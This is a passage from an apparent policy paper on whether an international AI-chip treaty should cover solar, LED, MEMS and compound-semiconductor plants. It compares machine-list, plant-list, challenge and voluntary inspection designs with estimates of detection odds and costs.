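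One objection to listing solar plants is that they would make the entries relevant to chip production harder to find. Solar plants could outnumber display plants by ten to one. Most of them are in China, and they alone might bring its total above 340 sites, the point at which the Chemical Weapons Convention's formula stops adding inspections. Each solar plant listed after that would make an inspection of a packaging line at a display plant less likely. The treaty body's staff would also spend much of their time correcting the addresses of panel assemblers.

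How much the exemption weakens the treaty depends on whether a solar plant is a better hiding place than factories that no version of the treaty would list, such as battery and drug plants. Polysilicon and module plants are no better. A cell plant is somewhat better because it already has gases and pure water, but a violator would still have to bring in every important machine and build the clean room, and could hide the work for the same money at a site with no connection to silicon. The exemption therefore seems right for all four stages, with some doubt about cells.

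Each government could partly address that doubt at little expense by keeping its own register of wafer and cell plants and showing the treaty body any entry on request, as the nuclear rules allow for the output of individual uranium mines. China could build on the lists its industry ministry already publishes of solar manufacturers that meet its standards, and officials will presumably need energy figures for each plant to enforce the September rules. If a customs record showed a cell maker importing etching machines for round wafers, inspectors could ask for that plant's entry and then for a visit, without first receiving entries for several hundred other plants.

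## Compound-semiconductor, LED and MEMS plants

An inspector can tell a solar plant from a logic fab because solar wafers are square and chip wafers are round. This test doesn't work for plants that make power chips, radio chips, LEDs or tiny sensors, which also use lithography to print patterns on round wafers.

SEMI, the trade association of chip-equipment makers, sells spreadsheets that list these factories individually. SEMI's *Power & Compound Fab Report* (2026) counts 768 fabs and production lines in volume production in 2025 and forecasts 787 by 2029. That total includes plants that make power chips from ordinary silicon. According to Compound Semiconductor's *SEMI Unveils Industry's First Power and Compound Fab Outlook*, an older edition linked 530 of its roughly 890 entries to compound materials. If the proportion still holds, about 450 of the 768 work with compound materials, including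 the LED plants.

| Group | Plants working in volume (rough estimate) | Usual wafers | Finest lines in normal production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound power and radio chips | 350 | 100 to 200 mm | 300 nanometres or wider for power, 100 to 250 for radio |
| LEDs | 100 | 100 to 150 mm, mostly sapphire | about a micrometre |
| MEMS | 200 to 250 | 150 and 200 mm, silicon | 350 nanometres or wider |

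The split between the first two rows is a guess, because SEMI's public summary does not count LED plants separately. China's share is also uncertain. SEMI's *Power and Compound Fab Capacity Projected to Top Record 10 Million Wafers* (2021) forecast that China would have 33 percent of power and compound capacity by 2023. If its share of plants matches its share of capacity, China has about 150 of the 450 plants, and probably more by now.

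### Power chips and radio chips

Silicon carbide makes good switches for electric cars because it withstands high voltages. These switches carry large currents and gain little from finer lines, so their makers use old lithography machines. But the makers are moving to larger, 200-millimetre wafers, as Semiconductor Today's *Planned 8-inch silicon carbide wafer fabs worldwide reach 14* (2024) reports, and this lets a plant use machines designed for older silicon fabs. The largest Chinese example may be a joint venture between STMicroelectronics and San'an, which TrendForce describes as in trial production and designed for about 480,000 of these wafers a year.

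A silicon carbide plant looks much like an old logic fab from the inside. An inspector could still recognise it by its furnaces, which heat its wafers to over 1,600°C, hot enough to melt a silicon wafer.

Radio chips need finer lines because a shorter transistor gate works at higher frequencies. Phones use gallium arsenide amplifiers, while base stations and radars increasingly use gallium nitride. Some makers draw the gates with an electron-beam writer, which traces the pattern directly onto the wafer and can draw lines as fine as those on an AI chip. A treaty that listed every machine able to print lines that fine would include electron-beam writers.

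Single-beam electron-beam writers would be nearly useless for making processors because they are so slow. At typical beam currents, one machine would need days or weeks to draw a single dense layer on one 300-millimetre wafer. The forty wafers that could yield a thousand H100s would take it months or years per layer. Multi-beam writers are much faster, but radio-chip plants have little use for them.

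### What a radar-chip plant would want to hide

A modern radar antenna contains hundreds or thousands of small amplifiers, and gallium nitride is the preferred material for new ones. According to SMM's *Third-Generation Semiconductor Industry Development Report (2025) Unveiled at 2026 Jiufengshan Forum* (2026), security and aerospace customers bought about 7.2 billion yuan of the 11.9 billion yuan of gallium-nitride radio electronics sold in China in 2025. American plants have military customers too. According to a list of 2020 projects compiled by the Chinese research group CASA Research, the US Department of Defense gave the chipmaker Qorvo $75 million for a centre to package radio chips for radars, electronic warfare and satellites.

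Output may be the most sensitive number at such a plant. Suppose a fighter radar has 1,500 amplifiers and a wafer yields 500 good ones, so each radar takes three wafers. A rival who learned that the plant had processed 3,000 wafers for the air force could infer that it had made amplifiers for about 1,000 radars. Reporting a range, as in an ordinary chemical declaration, would hide some of this, but a military plant might refuse to report even that.

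The transistor design is also secret, because it helps reveal a radar's frequencies and power output. Companies would guard their crystal-growth recipes too, for the same commercial reasons that made drug makers oppose random visits.

Managed access could protect most of this. In challenge inspections, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a host to remove papers, log off computers, shroud equipment, and limit sample tests to checking whether a listed chemical is present. At a radar-chip plant, the company would lock away its masks and finished chips before the team arrived and cover the wafers waiting between machines, but leave the lithography machines' nameplates and loading ports in view. Many of the secrets are in the crystal-growth rooms and test chambers, so inspectors could see only a few of these, chosen at random from the floor plan.

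A shroud could also hide a machine that should not be there, so inspectors need a way to check what is under it without seeing it. They can do this with measurements that give only a yes or a no. For a shrouded machine, the inspector could check whether an empty carrier for 300-millimetre wafers fits the loading port. For a covered wafer, an X-ray instrument could test for gallium, which these radio chips contain and an AI processor does not in any noticeable amount. The instrument would show a green or red light instead of the reading. American and Russian inspectors similarly used neutron detectors under the New START treaty to confirm a host's declaration that a covered object was not a nuclear warhead.

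The host would worry that the instrument stored more than it showed, and the inspectors would worry that the host had tampered with it. The inspectors could bring several identical instruments, use one chosen at random, and leave another for the host to take apart.

Radar packaging is harder to deal with. A centre like Qorvo's combines different chips in one package, as AI chip packagers do, so its lines might meet a treaty's trigger for packaging plants. Inspectors there would want to know whether a sealed package contains stacked memory. An X-ray could show this, but the same image would show the layout of the radar module, and the host would have to trust software to discard the image.

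The governments most likely to negotiate this treaty would probably rather have an exemption than accept any of these methods. The American version of the Additional Protocol lets Washington exclude places and activities that it decides are of direct national security significance. Beijing would ask for the same right and could use it to exclude many of its gallium-nitride plants.

The exemption would do less damage than it seems, because every large state already has closed military sites where it could build a small chip line without having to fit it around radar production.

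### American export officers in Chinese plants

Foreign officials already visit Chinese chip plants, but under export law rather than a treaty. When a company ships a controlled machine to China, officers from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may visit the buyer to check that the machine is there and is being used as the buyer promised. They can also visit before the sale. According to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*, these end-use checks can cover goods that needed no licence.

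Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* describes a typical visit. A letter, usually from the US embassy or consulate, names the transactions being checked. The officer meets someone who understands the business and someone who knows about the purchase, reads the invoices, waybills and customs papers, and asks to see the item. This narrow access would suit a radar-chip plant, because the officer needs to reach only one machine and does not need to see other rooms. However, finding that machine where it should be does not rule out an undeclared one elsewhere.

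China obstructed these checks for years, according to USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004). In April 2004 a Chinese vice-minister of commerce and the American official in charge of export controls exchanged letters that set out a procedure, and the visits became more routine. The text of the letters is classified. The best public account of what followed at chip plants is *Export Controls* (2008), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

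From 2002 to 2007 the Commerce Department approved 1,466 licences to ship chipmaking equipment and materials to China, and 903 of them required a check after delivery. GAO called the number of checks made limited, but Commerce would not let it publish the figures, saying they would show violators which goods the department watched most closely.

In 2007 Commerce introduced a lighter system for trusted companies, called "validated end-users", which could buy approved equipment without individual licences if they kept records and agreed to visits. Commerce could also restrict the kinds of chip they made with the equipment. A treaty would place a similar restriction on a sensor plant with a good etching machine. But Commerce launched the scheme without first agreeing the visits with Beijing. That October, China's commerce ministry prohibited Chinese organisations from hosting foreign officials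 for export-control investigations without its permission. By September 2008 the two governments had postponed the only visit Commerce had requested, and the American export officer in Beijing did not know of any procedure for visits.

The United States ended the arrangement for foreign-owned plants. BIS's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) announced that foreign chipmakers in China would lose the status. Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China* reports that the two Korean companies received one-year licences for 2026 instead. A chip treaty that offered lighter inspections to cooperative plants would need to prevent any single government from withdrawing the offer unilaterally.

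China also allowed no ordinary checks for more than two years before October 2022, when BIS introduced penalties for refusal. A company that BIS cannot check goes on the Unverified List and loses access to licence exceptions. If the host government still blocks the check 60 days later, BIS begins moving the company to the Entity List, which usually means American goods sold to it need a licence. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* (2022) reports that BIS put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List at once, including the memory-chip maker YMTC.

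By December an American official was describing the Chinese ministry as more forthcoming, though he said he had seen such changes of attitude before (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022)). BIS completed more than 130 checks in China within about a year of the new policy, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024).

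That is more than six times the 20 visits a year that OPCW inspectors may make to China's Schedule 3 and ordinary chemical plants, and the visitors worked for a rival government. BIS had only two export control officers in Beijing and one in Hong Kong, so each check must have been short, and many were probably at trading companies rather than factories. Even so, China does not object in principle to frequent foreign visits to its companies.

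China accepted visits by American officers because its companies wanted American goods. A treaty body would not have that leverage over a plant that runs on Chinese machines, and more Chinese plants do so every year. Chinese officers also have no matching programme of visits to American chip plants. Beijing might well agree to narrow checks on named machines if its own inspectors could carry out the same checks in Arizona and Texas.

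### LED plants

Most LED plants make their chips on sapphire, an insulator that cannot replace the silicon in an ordinary processor. According to TrendForce's *LED Industry Quarterly Update* (2026), the top ten makers accounted for 93 percent of LED chip sales to outside customers in 2025. Four of the top five are from mainland China, and the other, Ennostar, is Taiwanese. Many more companies package LED chips into lamps and screens, and their plants have even less to do with processors. By SMM's figures, chip-making accounted for 26.8 billion yuan of the Chinese LED industry's 103.7 billion in 2025.

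A treaty body would therefore learn from a declaration where some clean rooms are, but almost nothing about AI chips. The treaty could extend the solar exemption to LED wafers, chips and packages, with the same conditions about round silicon wafers, chip packaging and buildings that change use. Those conditions would matter for makers of micro-LED displays, some of whom bond tiny LEDs to silicon wafers that carry control circuits. A plant that started doing this on 200- or 300-millimetre wafers would lose its exemption and have to explain the new line.

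As with solar companies, the exemption should apply to individual sites rather than whole companies. San'an, which was first in TrendForce's ranking, could then keep its LED plants off the list while its silicon-carbide plant with STMicroelectronics stayed on it.

### MEMS plants

SEMI's *MEMS & Sensors Fab Report* (2026) lists 467 facilities and lines for 2018 to 2029, including laboratories, planned and closed plants, and factories that make image sensors. A SEMI forecast in Evertiq's *MEMS and sensors fab capacity to grow 25% through 2023* (2019) put plants making only image sensors at 40 percent of the total. An older edition of the SEMI report classed 353 of its 428 entries as volume fabs. Using these proportions to remove image-sensor plants and entries that aren't volume fabs from the 2026 list leaves about 230 plants.

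No free source gives a count of MEMS plants in China, which SEMI expected in 2019 to have the third-largest capacity by 2023. Doug Sparks, chief technology officer of the Chinese sensor maker Hanking Electronics, says companies built 150- and 200-millimetre MEMS plants there between 2015 and 2020. He mentions 75 fabs, but that figure includes ordinary chip fabs.

Before that, companies mostly made MEMS in older fabs built for ordinary chips, and some still do. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, may run sensors and simple control chips through the same machines in the same week. It would be normal for an inspector to find silicon wafers with transistors on them in such a plant.

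MEMS plants are relevant to AI chips because they etch deep, narrow holes, and each memory die in a stack of high-bandwidth memory needs thousands of these. An H100 has five working stacks of eight memory dies, so a thousand H100s need 40,000 dies. At about 120 square millimetres each, those dies would take about 80 wafers of 300 millimetres.

Most MEMS lines cannot load 300-millimetre wafers. Specialist firms can cut these wafers down to 200 millimetres, but this wastes more than half the area, so the same job would take about 180 smaller wafers. A large sensor line starts that many in a day or two. The violator would still have to get the memory wafers from a memory fab, probably half-finished, because memory makers usually etch the holes before adding the last wiring layers. A MEMS plant could therefore help finish diverted memory but could not replace the fab that made it.

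### Is a MEMS foundry a chip factory?

Compound-semiconductor, LED and MEMS plants need a separate duty only if the treaty's definition of "chip factory" doesn't cover them. Existing laws differ on whether such plants count as chip factories, for example in the case of two Chinese foundries. Silex Microsystems built a 200-millimetre plant in Beijing that makes MEMS. UNT, which the chipmaker SMIC helped to found in Shaoxing in 2018, makes MEMS, power chips and analogue chips, some of them on 300-millimetre wafers.

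| Legal definition | Silex, Beijing | UNT, Shaoxing |
|---|---|---|
| US export rules: a facility that makes "advanced-node" chips | Not covered | Not covered, on its published products |
| EU Chips Act: a "chip" has various functional elements on one piece of semiconductor | Depends on the sensor | Covered |
| US CHIPS Act subsidy rules: semiconductors include devices for sensing and actuation | Covered | Covered |

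The US export rules define advanced-node logic as chips made at 16/14 nanometres or finer, or with non-planar transistors. Neither foundry makes such chips. The rules' advanced-node category also includes memory dies with more than 3,000 vertical connections. A MEMS plant could become an advanced-node facility by etching the holes for these connections for a violator, but the treaty needs to provide grounds for inspecting the plant before that happens.

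The same rules apply to particular facilities, so they may not cover an older fab next door. BIS advises exporters to be wary if a bridge or tunnel connects the two. A treaty should go further at mixed foundries and cover every connected building, since wafers move between the buildings in sealed carriers.

Under the EU Chips Act, whether a MEMS plant makes chips could depend on what its customers order. A pressure sensor with its amplifier on the same piece of silicon seems to count as a chip, but a microphone with only a membrane and electrodes may not, because its electronics are on a separate die. If a treaty copied this wording, lawyers would have to classify each product before anyone knew whether to declare the plant.

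Both cases fall under the American subsidy definition, which covers nearly everything, including silicon carbide and photonic devices. In 2024 the US Treasury extended the related tax credit to makers of solar wafers. Such a broad definition suits a subsidy, where companies want to qualify, but in a treaty it would bring back all the solar wafer and LED plants that the exemptions remove.

Dutch export rules avoid the problem by listing lithography machines, such as those that print lines of 45 nanometres or less with very accurate alignment. Neither foundry is likely to need such a machine for its usual products. The words "potentially producing" in Scher and colleagues' draft could refer to either the narrow category in the American export rules or the broad one in the subsidy rules.

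A better definition would be any building where someone patterns round silicon wafers of 200 millimetres or more. It would cover both foundries but exclude plants that use only sapphire, gallium arsenide or silicon carbide. SEMI's *Global 200mm Fabs to Reach Record High Capacity by 2026* tracked 335 fabs and lines of that size worldwide in 2023 and put China's share of capacity at 22 percent. Assuming again that China's share of plants matches its share of capacity, it would have about 75 of them, in addition to its 300-millimetre fabs. The definition would miss MEMS plants that use only 150-millimetre wafers, but those are the least useful for finishing memory.

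Drafters could combine this with a presumption like one in American export law. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the advanced logic chips that fabricators and packagers export are presumed to belong in the controlled AI category unless the company shows otherwise. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect in November, makes that presumption harder to overcome. A treaty could likewise presume that any building within the wafer definition is a chip factory. A sensor plant would then get the lighter duty by declaring its products and lithography machines, and inspectors could check both in a day.

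The case for declaration and inspection duties is stronger for MEMS plants than for compound-semiconductor or LED plants. MEMS plants work on silicon, as AI chip factories do, they can do one step of AI memory production, and some already make ordinary chips. Covering them would also add little work for governments, because many would count as chip factories under any sensible definition. There is almost no reason to cover LED plants.

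Radio-chip plants with military customers would resist most strongly, but a treaty can cover MEMS plants without overcoming that resistance. It could require each radio-chip plant to give its address and state that it neither processes silicon logic nor packages AI chips, and allow a visit only to settle a specific question, as the IAEA does with nuclear workshops. Plants that package several chips together for radars should face a stricter rule, because a statement alone would leave a possible AI chip packaging line unchecked.

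## Four ways to write the obligation, with their costs and chances of detection

A chip treaty could deal with adjacent plants in four ways.

| Design | What a state reports about adjacent plants | Who receives inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge only | Nothing | Any site that another state accuses |
| Machine list | Every site that holds a listed machine | Sites drawn at random from the list |
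| Plant list | Every plant above a set size | Sites drawn at random from the list |
| Voluntary notices | Whatever it chooses | Sites whose government invites a visit |

Under the machine list and the plant list, states would keep the right to request a challenge inspection. The calculations below use China as the example, because it probably has more of these plants than any other country and would have to agree to the rules.

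### How many plants China would have to list

Nobody publishes a count of China's adjacent plants, so the figures here come from multiplying the midpoint of each industry's worldwide estimate by an assumed Chinese share.

| Plants | World | Assumed Chinese share | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | 75 | just under half | 35 |
| Compound power and radio chips | 350 | a third | 115 |
| MEMS | 225 | 22% | 50 |
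| LED | 100 | a third | 35 |
| Solar wafers and cells | 340 | 90% | 310 |
| Polysilicon and solar modules | 630 | 80% | 505 |

The total for China is about 1,050 plants. Without the polysilicon and module plants it is about 550, and without any solar or LED plants it is about 200. Any of these totals could be wrong by a third or more, but the differences between them are larger than that.

### Challenge inspections only

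A treaty that relied on challenge inspections would cost almost nothing to run, because companies would file no forms and honest ones would probably never see an inspector. It would also have the widest reach, because a state could request a visit to an exempt solar plant or to a warehouse with no connection to chips.

The risk may also be too small to justify anything more. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that secretly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult", and that international rules and whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect an attempt. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, go further and say that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today. Both judgements are about building a factory in secret. A covert chip line inside a lawful sensor plant would already have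 a building, staff and gas supplies, though it would still lack the machines that are hardest to obtain.

The weakness is that detection requires four steps. Somebody must notice the line, a government must be willing to make the accusation, the Executive Council must let the inspection go ahead, and the inspectors must find the line. If each step had a 50% chance, the line would be detected one time in sixteen. The search is probably the easiest step, since a company could not remove a lithography machine in 24 hours, but even if inspectors always found the line, the chance of detection would be only one in eight. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which suggests that a 50% chance of an accusation is too high an estimate.

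This design would depend more on national intelligence than the others would. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines inspections of suspect sites with satellite images and open sources to find hidden data centres. Satellite images would help less with a production line inside an existing factory, but a treaty could at least forbid states to hide new construction from satellites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that all seven bans on concealment in the Uppsala database are in bilateral treaties, so a ban in a multilateral treaty would be new.

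### Drafting the machine list

Export-control lists already define lithography machines by what they can print. Under the wording in the European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1* (2022), a machine that projects patterns onto wafers is on the list if its light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, or if it can print features of 45 nanometres or less. Officials calculate that size with a formula:

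smallest feature = *K* × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and *K* is a constant that the list sets. An older copy of the American list, Westcon-Comstor's *Annex a ECCN categories*, has the same two thresholds and a *K* of 0.35. Since 2023 the American rules have used 0.25, the theoretical limit for a single exposure. The choice of *K* matters a great deal for immersion machines, which print through a layer of water.

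| Type of machine | Wavelength (nm) | Typical best aperture | Smallest feature, *K* = 0.35 | Smallest feature, *K* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-line | 365 | 0.65 | 197 nm | 140 nm |
| Krypton fluoride (KrF) | 248 | 0.80 | 109 nm | 78 nm |
| Argon fluoride, dry | 193 | 0.93 | 73 nm | 52 nm |
| Argon fluoride, immersion | 193 | 1.35 | 50 nm | 36 nm |
| Extreme ultraviolet | 13.5 | 0.33 | 14 nm | 10 nm |

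The older definition uses a *K* of 0.35, which puts immersion machines just outside the 45-nanometre limit. SMIC made its 7-nanometre chips on immersion machines, so a treaty that copied this definition would leave out the most useful machine a violator could realistically buy.

The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) argues for export rules based on a machine's measurable properties, such as its wavelength, aperture and alignment accuracy. Rules based on what the buyer says it will make are easy to get around, and SMIC has been testing a machine designed for 28-nanometre chips for use at 7 nanometres. The institute wants to keep such machines out of China, but the same criteria would also work in a treaty that lets China keep them and requires it to declare where they are.

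Even with the right *K*, a 45-nanometre threshold would produce an almost empty list, because adjacent plants have no normal use for machines that fine. Finding one in a display factory would be serious, but inspectors would have almost no declared plants to choose from for spot checks. A 130-nanometre threshold would add the KrF machines that some radio-chip plants and sensor foundries own, but leave out i-line machines, which are common in power-chip and sensor plants.

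Lithography is only part of the American list. BIS (2024) revised several categories of chipmaking equipment that December, and Blank Rome's *BIS Issues Significant New Round of Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024) gives the codes for foreign-made machines that the new rules reach. They include etching machines (3B001.c), deposition machines (3B001.d) and inspection equipment (3B002.c). American officials wrote many of these definitions with the most advanced chips in mind, so drafters would have to test each one against what sensor and power-chip plants own. A workable trigger might combine the lithography entry with the thresholds suggested earlier for packaging and a new one for etching:

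> Each state shall declare every site, other than a plant already under monitoring, that held any of the following, whether installed, stored or in parts, at any time in the previous calendar year:
>
> (a) a machine that projects patterns onto wafers with light of a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, or that can print features of 130 nanometres or less, calculated with *K* = 0.25;
>
> (b) a machine that stamps patterns of 45 nanometres or less onto wafers;
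>
> (c) a machine that can etch holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide in round silicon wafers 200 millimetres or more across;
>
> (d) a line that packages chips with wiring of 5 micrometres or finer, in packages more than 40 millimetres on a side.

The word "held" covers machines in closed factories, and "in parts" covers a machine that arrives in pieces through several countries. The American Enterprise Institute considers such piecemeal shipment a real but difficult way around export rules. The declaration would give each machine's serial number. Two rules that Scher and colleagues drafted for AI chips would also suit these machines. The first requires 14 days' notice before a chip moves, and the second treats broken chips as working ones until the treaty body certifies their destruction. Without the second rule, a company could report a working scanner as scrap and send it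 to a hidden line.

No source shows how many Chinese plants hold such machines. A reasonable guess is 60, made up of 30 sensor plants that etch 200-millimetre wafers, 20 radio- and power-chip plants with fine lithography, and 10 display plants that package chips or build tiny screens on silicon.

### Checking the machine list against sales and service records

The list would need to be nearly complete, because one missing immersion machine could in about 17 hours do all the exposures for forty wafers, which could yield a thousand H100s. Such a machine can expose at least 275 wafers an hour, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and a 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, a dozen or so of which are repeated up to four times. If the line wasted nine wafers in ten, the exposures for a thousand H100s would take a week.

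Companies outside China hold most of the evidence about lithography machines. Dutch companies had 79 percent of the world market in 2024 and Japanese companies 17 percent, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Chinese companies' share was negligible overall and 4 percent for i-line machines, which the proposed threshold leaves out. A treaty body could ask ASML, Nikon and Canon for the serial number and delivery address of every listed machine and compare them with the declarations.

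Service records are better still, because they show where a machine is now. Immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does it on site in China. China has several hundred of these machines. If the number is 300, which is plausible, ASML and its customers would generate about 600 dated service records a year. A machine that disappeared from its declared factory would miss a service within about six months, whereas random inspections of 6.5 percent of plants a year would take about fifteen years on average to reach that factory.

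American policy may remove this evidence. The American Enterprise Institute recommends stopping ASML from servicing China's more capable machines, and the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would ban both sales and servicing. Tom's Hardware reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill 36 to 8 in late April. If Chinese engineers took over the maintenance, only Chinese companies would know where the machines were.

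Records are much weaker for etching and deposition machines, because China increasingly makes its own. Domestic machines made up 35 percent of the Chinese chip industry's equipment in 2025, up ten points in a year, according to van Gerven's *China’s chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (2026). In September, Financial News' *China's Semiconductor Equipment Self-Reliance Exceeds 35%* (2026) put the share above that level, citing Deloitte China. The share varies widely, and Asia Times puts it at 50 to 60 percent for etching machines for older types of chip.

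The Chinese government is pushing chip factories to use more domestic equipment. Companies that want to build or expand a factory must show that at least half of its equipment is Chinese, with some leeway for the most advanced lines, according to a Reuters report summarised by SiliconANGLE (2025). The next target is reportedly 70% by 2027 (TrendForce, *China Reportedly Ramps Up Chip Tool Push, Sets 70% Target by 2027*, 2026).

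Chinese lithography machines will probably replace foreign ones too, but more slowly. According to TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026), the Shanghai toolmaker SMEE is already displacing foreign rivals in i-line machines. SMEE staff said in March that its systems were in mass production (City News Service, *Chip Firms Signal 'Localized Supply Chain' at SEMICON China 2026*, 2026). SMIC is thought to want a Chinese immersion machine in its 28-nanometre production in 2027. Tom's Hardware thinks chips below 10 nanometres are unlikely to be made with only Chinese lithography before 2030. Foreign records could therefore confirm item (a) of the trigger quite well for a year or two, and less well each year after that.

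Commercial market data could not fill the gap. CSET relies on self-reported company revenue, and its data do not show where a machine went or include machines that a conglomerate builds for its own use. The treaty would have to require toolmakers to declare their sales, as the Additional Protocol does for makers of centrifuge parts. But a Chinese toolmaker and a Chinese sensor plant would both report through Beijing, so matching records would prove little if the government were the violator. Inspectors could at least compare serial numbers. If they had seen machines 41, 43 and 44 at declared sites, they could ask where machine 42 was.

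### The plant list

A plant list would require a declaration from every display, solar, compound-semiconductor, LED or MEMS plant with more than, for example, 1,000 square metres of clean room, whether or not it was still operating. Inspectors would then visit a random sample, as they do at ordinary chemical plants.

The main argument for it is that a government could not easily leave a plant out, because large factories are hard to conceal and commercial lists of fabs would reveal an omission. A machine list would be easier to evade. A company that had secretly installed a scanner would not declare it, and spot checks could never reach the scanner unless the site already held another listed machine.

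A plant list would also make tips more useful. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a factory in Hefei has bought carriers for 300-millimetre wafers. If the factory is not on any list, the purchase is only odd, and the owner can explain it however it likes. If the government has declared that the factory makes only LCD panels on glass, the purchase contradicts the declaration. The treaty body could ask about it without accusing anyone of making AI chips, and an honest company could usually answer in a letter.

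The drawback is that nearly all the visits would go to harmless plants. Plants could also evade the threshold, because a 500-square-metre line fits easily in a 950-square-metre clean room, which is below it. A lower threshold would cover that clean room but also many small laboratories and sensor firms.

### What the odds come to

The next table applies the chemical treaty's annual cap to each list, assuming that each year's draw is independent, every site on a list is equally likely to be drawn, and inspectors always recognise a hidden line when they visit. A site's chance of at least one visit in five years is then 1 − (1 − *v*/*N*)^5, where *v* is the number of visits a year and *N* the number of sites.

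| List for China | Sites | Visits a year | Chance of a visit in one year | In five years | Inspector-days to visit every site yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All plants, with solar and LED | 1,050 | 20 | 1.9% | 9% | 8,700 |
| Without polysilicon and module plants | 550 | 20 | 3.6% | 17% | 4,600 |
| Without any solar or LED plants | 200 | 13 | 6.5% | 29% | 1,700 |
| Machine list | 60 | 6 | 10% | 41% | 500 |
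| Machine list without the cap | 60 | 20 | 33% | 87% | 500 |

The cap reduces the advantage of a short list. Cutting the list from 1,050 sites to 60 also cuts the visits from 20 to 6, so the yearly odds rise only about fivefold. With a fixed 20 visits, they would rise about seventeenfold.

The five-year figures are optimistic for two reasons. A hidden line might need only two years to be built and used, and the chance of a visit in that time is about 13 percent under the 200-plant list and 19 percent under the machine list. Inspectors could also visit the plant and fail to recognise the line. If they recognised it half the time, the five-year chance of detection would fall to 15 percent under the 200-plant list, 23 percent under the machine list, and 60 percent under the machine list without the cap.

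The table also overstates the machine list's chance of detection, because its odds apply only to sites on the list. If a government hid its line in one of the 200 plants at random, the chance that the plant was among the 60 on the list would be 30 percent. The machine list would then lead to a visit within five years in 12 percent of cases, or 26 percent without the cap. The 200-plant list would do so in 29 percent, with only 13 visits a year. A government that deliberately chose an unlisted plant would face no risk from spot checks. The machine list is better only if listed sites are much more likely hiding places, or if service records expose undeclared machines.

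Drafters could use both lists together. All 200 plants would file a short declaration, and the 60 with listed machines would be more likely to be inspected. If 8 of the 13 yearly visits went to those 60, each would have a 51 percent chance of a visit in five years, compared with 17 percent for each of the other 140. As a precedent, Part IX of the chemical treaty lets member states decide how to divide inspections between plants that work with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine and the rest (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site).

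### Would these odds deter anyone?

Whether a given chance of exposure deters a government depends on what it would lose. If hiding a line is worth *G* to the government when it succeeds, exposure costs it *L*, and the chance of exposure is *p*, cheating does not pay when

*L* > *G* × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

To deter cheating, the loss would have to be about ten times the gain if the chance of exposure is 9 percent, two and a half times at 29 percent, and less than a fifth at 87 percent. For a thousand H100s, perhaps $30 million worth of hardware, even the lowest chance of exposure in the table would probably deter a government that valued the treaty. It would not deter one that expected the hidden chips to give it a lasting military lead, or that planned to leave the treaty anyway.

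Much of the deterrent effect would come from forcing violators to work elsewhere. A government could avoid every listed plant by using a warehouse or a military site, but it would have to build the clean room, gas supply and waste treatment from scratch, which would add cost, time and people who might talk. This also limits the value of a long list, since a violator would gain almost nothing by hiding in a module factory.

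### What it would cost

The visits themselves would take little inspector time. An OPCW visit to an ordinary chemical plant took 8.3 inspector-days on average in 2024, so 13 visits to China would take about 110 inspector-days and 20 visits about 170. The OPCW used 3,530 inspector-days on all its inspections and missions that year. Visiting all 1,050 Chinese plants every year would take about two and a half times that.

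Dividing the OPCW's 2026 verification budget by those 3,530 days gives about €9,400 a day. This is an upper limit, because the budget also pays for headquarters staff and laboratories. At that rate, one visit would cost up to €78,000, 13 visits about €1 million, and yearly visits to all 1,050 plants around €82 million, as much as the OPCW's entire annual budget.

A shortage of qualified inspectors might limit inspections more than a shortage of money. Few people can tell a lawful etching line from a suspicious one, and the OPCW already loses experienced staff because it caps their employment at seven years, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

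No published figures exist for what companies would pay. If a declaration took two working days and a visit, including preparation, took fifteen, the 200-plant list would take Chinese companies about 600 working days a year, or about three full-time employees. The full list of 1,050 plants would need about eleven employees, and the machine list about one. Companies would worry much more about their secrets and about what a government might do with the list.

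Under the challenge-only design, companies would normally pay nothing, but the few that were inspected would suffer more than under routine inspections. Unlike a routine visit, a challenge inspection would follow a public accusation, so customers might stay away even if the inspectors found nothing. The visit could also last days.

### Voluntary notices

Voluntary notices would cost the least and could start before any treaty is signed. A display maker selling an old building, or a solar company installing unusual machines, could announce it through its government and offer a visit. The United States and China could try this in the AI dialogue they agreed to in September, without first agreeing which plants must report. Companies with nothing to hide might welcome a way to end rumours that a plant is being converted to make chips.

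A missing notice would be stronger evidence of a hidden line if more of the other owners sent notices. Suppose one of 200 plants hides a line and its owner sends no notice. If 90 percent of the honest owners send one, only about 20 innocent plants will also lack a notice, and each plant without one has about a one in 21 chance of being the guilty plant. If 30 percent send one, the chance is about one in 140, not much better than the one in 200 from picking a plant at random.

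A violator could also send a false notice. Inspectors would check it only if invited, so lying would be safer than staying silent. The OPCW has to correct errors even in compulsory declarations that it inspects, and voluntary ones would be less accurate. This design would mostly help honest plants avoid suspicion and would almost never expose a dishonest one.

### Equal treatment and China's consent

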